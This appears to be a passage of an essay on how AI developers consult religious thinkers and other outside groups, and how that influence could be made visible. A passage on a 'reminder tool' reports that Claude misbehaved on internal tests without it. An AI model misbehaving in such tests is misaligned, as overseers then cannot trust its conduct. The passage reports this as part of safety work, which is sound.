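Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the industry about public participation. According to Kallina and colleagues' summary, the interviewees knew the recommended methods but rarely saw their employers use them, often because of the time and money required. Groves and colleagues had chosen interviewees who favoured participation, so these methods may be used even less elsewhere in the industry.

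### Anthropic's talks with religious thinkers

Anthropic's 2026 talks with religious scholars are the best-documented recent case of a leading developer seeking this kind of advice. The company had already asked people from different fields and traditions to comment on the constitution it published that January. *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune, draws on interviews with 20 people involved. Christopher Olah, a co-founder who leads research into how Claude works internally, began contacting religious thinkers in the fall of 2025. Anthropic has since brought in dozens of scholars from around the world.

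The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* reports that about 15 Christians from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business spent two days at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in late March. Some invitations came through personal contacts. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that Brian Patrick Green, who teaches AI ethics at a Catholic university, heard about the meeting through a friend of a friend after Anthropic had asked for names. Greg Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith, an organization that advises technology companies, got an email.

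Staff explained the models in lay terms, and the guests then responded. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told ABC News (*To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, 2026) that the questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot to learn to read. The group also discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or might harm themselves, how it should regard being shut down, and whether it could be a "child of God".

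Cootsona's account in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens* shows how hard such advice can be to use. Staff described an earlier discussion about users in despair. A Catholic had suggested that Claude remind these users that they are children of God and can find a way back through repentance. A Buddhist thinker had said that the problem is attachment, and that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate both views, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that. Claude could ask about a person's beliefs and answer accordingly, but it would still need an answer for people who don't want to discuss them.

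A second meeting in late April brought in Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Mormons and Greek Orthodox Christians, as well as investors. One of the investors, Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and member of the Baha'i community, recalls in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026) that a key question was what religious traditions could contribute to training a model that makes people less lonely instead of more.

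In May Anthropic published its own account, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. By then it had talked with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, including clergy and academics. The company hoped the talks might inform the constitution, the values it trains Claude to have, and the behaviours it tests for. It wanted to learn how good character forms and holds up under pressure, not to align Claude with any one tradition. It planned to talk next with legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions, including about AI's effects on work and the distribution of power.

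There is better public evidence that Anthropic influenced its guests than that the guests influenced Claude. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, one purpose of the talks was to raise the possibility that AI systems are conscious. Many guests arrived sceptical and left ready to take the idea seriously, and at least a few were convinced. Green told The Washington Post that the question was not central to the March meetings, so it may have been more important at some meetings than at others.

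### The reminder tool

At least one idea from the talks led to an experiment. In a session with scholars who combine neuroscience with the study of character, participants repeatedly discussed how mentors can act as an outside conscience when someone feels pressure to betray their values. To test whether something similar would help a model, Anthropic's staff gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to receive a short reminder of its ethical commitments.

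Anthropic reports that Claude used the tool just before consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision-making, Claude misbehaved much less often on several internal tests.

Anthropic gave no figures, and it didn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to think. It could find out by comparing the same model without the tool, with a tool that returns a neutral message, and with the real reminder. If the neutral message worked as well as the reminder, the reminder's content would be irrelevant. Anthropic promised more results soon, but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026, and it has not said that any released model uses the tool.

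The experiment shows that an outside conversation can change what a company's researchers try. But the scholars supplied an observation about people, and Anthropic's staff designed a tool based on it. No religious community had asked for the tool, so even if it works, the experiment doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a request it found inconvenient.

### OpenAI and the Faith-AI Covenant

OpenAI has taken part in a similar effort in which organizations were more involved. Around the end of April 2026, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic met religious leaders in New York for the first Faith-AI Covenant roundtable. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organized it. The groups present included the Sikh Coalition, the Hindu Temple Society of North America, and Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Mormon bodies (CP24, 2026, carrying an Associated Press report).

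The organizers want companies eventually to abide by a shared set of norms or principles. It would be easier to check whether companies kept such a promise than whether they followed private advice, but only if the principles were specific. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, one of the participants, warned that religious communities have different priorities. As in the 2023 vote on Anthropic's principles, wording that everyone accepts may be too general to decide how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion or divorce.

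OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Somebody would have to choose the weights, and some beliefs can't be averaged, such as the Catholic and Buddhist views of the soul. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told ABC News that treating religion as a source of moral rules favours scriptural faiths, especially the Abrahamic ones, and can distort traditions whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics. A company that consults people from many traditions may therefore still misunderstand some of them if it asks everyone for principles.

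Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican, and Microsoft has also been in contact with religious leaders. CP24 reports that it is unclear how far companies act on what religious leaders tell them.

### What authority the guests have

Anthropic's guests were mostly thinkers from religious traditions, not representatives sent by congregations, so "more than 15 groups" doesn't mean that 15 organizations agreed to anything. Nicholas wrote as an investor and a believer. Cootsona heads an organization, but his article carries a notice that it may not reflect the organization's views.

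In Coyne's terms, such guests can offer evidence but have no authority to decide what Claude should do. Evidence may be enough for Anthropic's main question. A theologian who has studied how people acquire good character can make a useful argument even if nobody elected her, and Anthropic can judge the argument or test it, as it did with the reminder tool.

To learn what believers want, Anthropic would need to ask ordinary members of religious communities, including those who have drifted away. A Catholic philosopher can explain her church's teaching on divorce, but many Catholics disagree with it, and a divorced parishioner and a bishop may want different things from a chatbot.

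Some guests do hold religious office, including the Catholic priest Brendan McGuire and an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, one of its most senior leaders. An apostle can speak for the church's teaching with authority that a professor lacks. But members who accept that authority in matters of faith haven't necessarily agreed to let it shape a chatbot used by people of all religions and none.

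Secrecy makes it harder for members to object, and Saward considers objection an essential part of representation. The Salt Lake Tribune reports that many guests had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research, and that key aspects of many conversations had to stay confidential. The March meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what people said but not reveal who said it or who attended. These rules have legitimate purposes, since a company has research to protect and guests may speak more frankly. But a Sikh who disagrees with what a Sikh scholar told Anthropic may never hear about it as a result. ABC News notes that Anthropic doesn't list the traditions it has consulted.

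### The charge of participation washing

Participation washing means presenting consultation as shared decision-making when participants had little influence. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, describe it as using narrow forms of participation to hold off meaningful regulation. OpenAI was aware of the danger when it launched its grants for democratic inputs in 2023. Its call for proposals cited a paper on the problem, as Moats and Ganguly point out.

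The term doesn't quite fit Anthropic's talks, because the company has said only that they might inform its work. Scientific American instead considers the accusation of "ethics washing", that Anthropic borrowed religion's moral seriousness to improve its reputation. Green thinks Anthropic is sincere, and that religious thinkers would quickly notice if it weren't and cause a backlash. Some of the Christian guests at first wondered whether the company was looking for political allies, since it was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. All four participants who spoke to The Washington Post came to believe that Anthropic really wanted outside views.

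The attendees' impressions are some evidence that the staff were sincere, because they spent two days together. But Anthropic chose the attendees, and some of them hope to be involved again. More importantly, the staff could be sincere and still fail to act on the advice. Green himself recalled a question at the meeting about "what do we do with this information now that we have it".

Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, suggests judging companies by their actions and business incentives, whatever their intentions. Olah conceded part of this when he spoke at the Vatican in May beside Pope Leo XIV. He said that such incentives will always influence people at AI companies, however sincere they are, and asked for outside critics (Fortune, 2026). In the version of the speech on Anthropic's website, he names religious communities and civil society among the groups he wants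 to be more involved.

Other critics object to the subject of the talks. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told CP24 that the talks are "at best" a distraction. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute said that people first need to ask whether companies should build these systems at all. Better consultation about Claude's character can't fully answer Baker's objection, because a company that asks how to make its product good has already decided to make it. Participants would need a say at the highest level, including the power to decide against a project.

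### Whether advice has changed a model

No public record seems to show that a particular community organization's advice shaped a released model. The closest cases involve individuals rather than organizations. Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had voted on, and OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec after surveying a similar number of people. In Community Models, the communities' rules took effect, but members rarely used the chatbots.

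CP24 reports that religious and ethics leaders helped with Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, so they may have influenced its text. Outsiders can't tell which sentences their help changed without seeing the earlier drafts and the comments on them.

OpenAI's grant programme is the closest known case of a developer collecting input that then had no visible effect. Moats and Ganguly spoke or corresponded with members of six of the ten funded teams. The teams were mostly happy with the experience, and OpenAI did not try to steer them. But many had the impression that the company wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan.

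This evidence is about impressions, and some of the work continued. OpenAI invited some of the teams to collaborate and set up its Collective Alignment team. The programme may have influenced how OpenAI gathers opinions more than how its models behave. OpenAI had said from the start that the results would not be binding. Marci Harris, who works on civic technology, argued at a conference that a process with nothing at stake isn't democratic and amounts to "market research".

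A developer can also miss useful advice by asking for it in the wrong form. One team told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI preferred principles about what an AI should or shouldn't do. The two researchers held a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints about cultural stereotypes, but the teachers worried that if teachers across the country all used ChatGPT this way, students might learn to predict the questions. This warning isn't a principle, and a vote on principles would not have produced it, but a developer could act on it by testing how varied the model's quizzes are.

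Refusals leave even less trace, because a company rarely has a reason to announce advice it turned down. An organization that hears nothing can't tell whether the developer rejected its proposal, postponed it or never passed it on to anyone who could act. Cootsona came away from Anthropic thinking that AI decisions aren't all made in one place. The people who write a constitution may welcome a suggestion, but it may never reach those who design the training.

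### How to make influence visible

**Published input** is the simplest remedy, and it doesn't require the developer's permission. When Anthropic published its constitution, it invited outside critique. The Integrity Institute, a nonprofit network of people who work on online safety, responded with two posts. In the second (*Claude's AI Constitution Series*), Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend tying the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Because the recommendation is public, anyone can check whether a later version of the constitution follows it.

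A match would not prove that the Integrity Institute caused the change, since Anthropic might have planned it anyway or heard the same idea from others. But a dated proposal at least makes it possible to investigate whether it did. Organizations that advise a company privately should make sure any nondisclosure agreement lets them publish their own recommendations, without the company's research.

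**A reasoned response to each proposal** would reveal more. The developer would say whether it had accepted the proposal in full or in part, refused it, or decided to test it first. It would also say why, who decided, and which sentence, training data or test had changed. For example, a company might reply to the Integrity Institute that human rights treaties were written for governments and don't settle how a chatbot should comfort a widow. The Institute could then answer that argument.

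Answering thousands of survey comments one by one would be impractical, so a developer could group similar comments, as long as the people who made them could object to the grouping. Some reasons also have to stay private because, as Moats and Ganguly accept, details of a model's safeguards can help people get around them. In those cases, the developer could say that it had withheld its reasons to protect security and let an outside auditor see them.

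Before-and-after tests show whether an accepted proposal had any effect. Anthropic's constitution makes these tests easier to interpret. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that publishing the constitution lets people see which of Claude's behaviours the company intended. An organization that dislikes something Claude does can then work out whether to ask for a different rule or for better training on the existing one.

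*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a response on the forum LessWrong, asks Anthropic for more data on how the new constitution changed Claude's behaviour and for an overview of the training process. Much of the constitution is deliberately vague, so its effect depends heavily on how Anthropic trains Claude to follow it.

Comparing an old model with a new one can mislead, because developers change many things at once. Suppose an interfaith council proposes that a chatbot ask bereaved users whether they would like support from a religious community. The developer adds a sentence about this to its constitution. In tests, the old model asks the question in 20% of conversations and the new one in 45%. The developer then trains a second copy of the new model without the sentence, and this copy asks in 40% of conversations. The sentence therefore accounts for 5 of the 25 percentage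 points of increase.

The testers would need about 1,530 conversations with each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 45%. The council should write the test questions and keep some of them secret until training is over, so the developer can't train the model to pass them.

Only the developer can make the second copy. Outsiders could instead test a rival's models from the same two dates. If they also went from 20% to 40% without the council's advice, a general trend would probably explain most of the change. This comparison is less reliable because the rival may have received similar advice from someone else.

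**A right to withdraw endorsement** gives an organization some power if the developer ignores its input. When a developer names the organizations it consulted, readers may assume that those organizations approve of the result. The agreement should therefore let an organization see how the developer describes its role, remove its name after a major change to the model or constitution, and publicly explain why. The developer should then post a notice of the withdrawal wherever it had mentioned the organization's support.

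A developer can keep using an organization's advice after the organization withdraws its name. An organization that withdraws also loses its access to the developer, so a small charity with no other way to reach the company may stay on the list even when it is unhappy. The right to withdraw would be most useful to well-known bodies such as national churches, whose departure would attract attention. Several small organizations could agree in advance to leave together.
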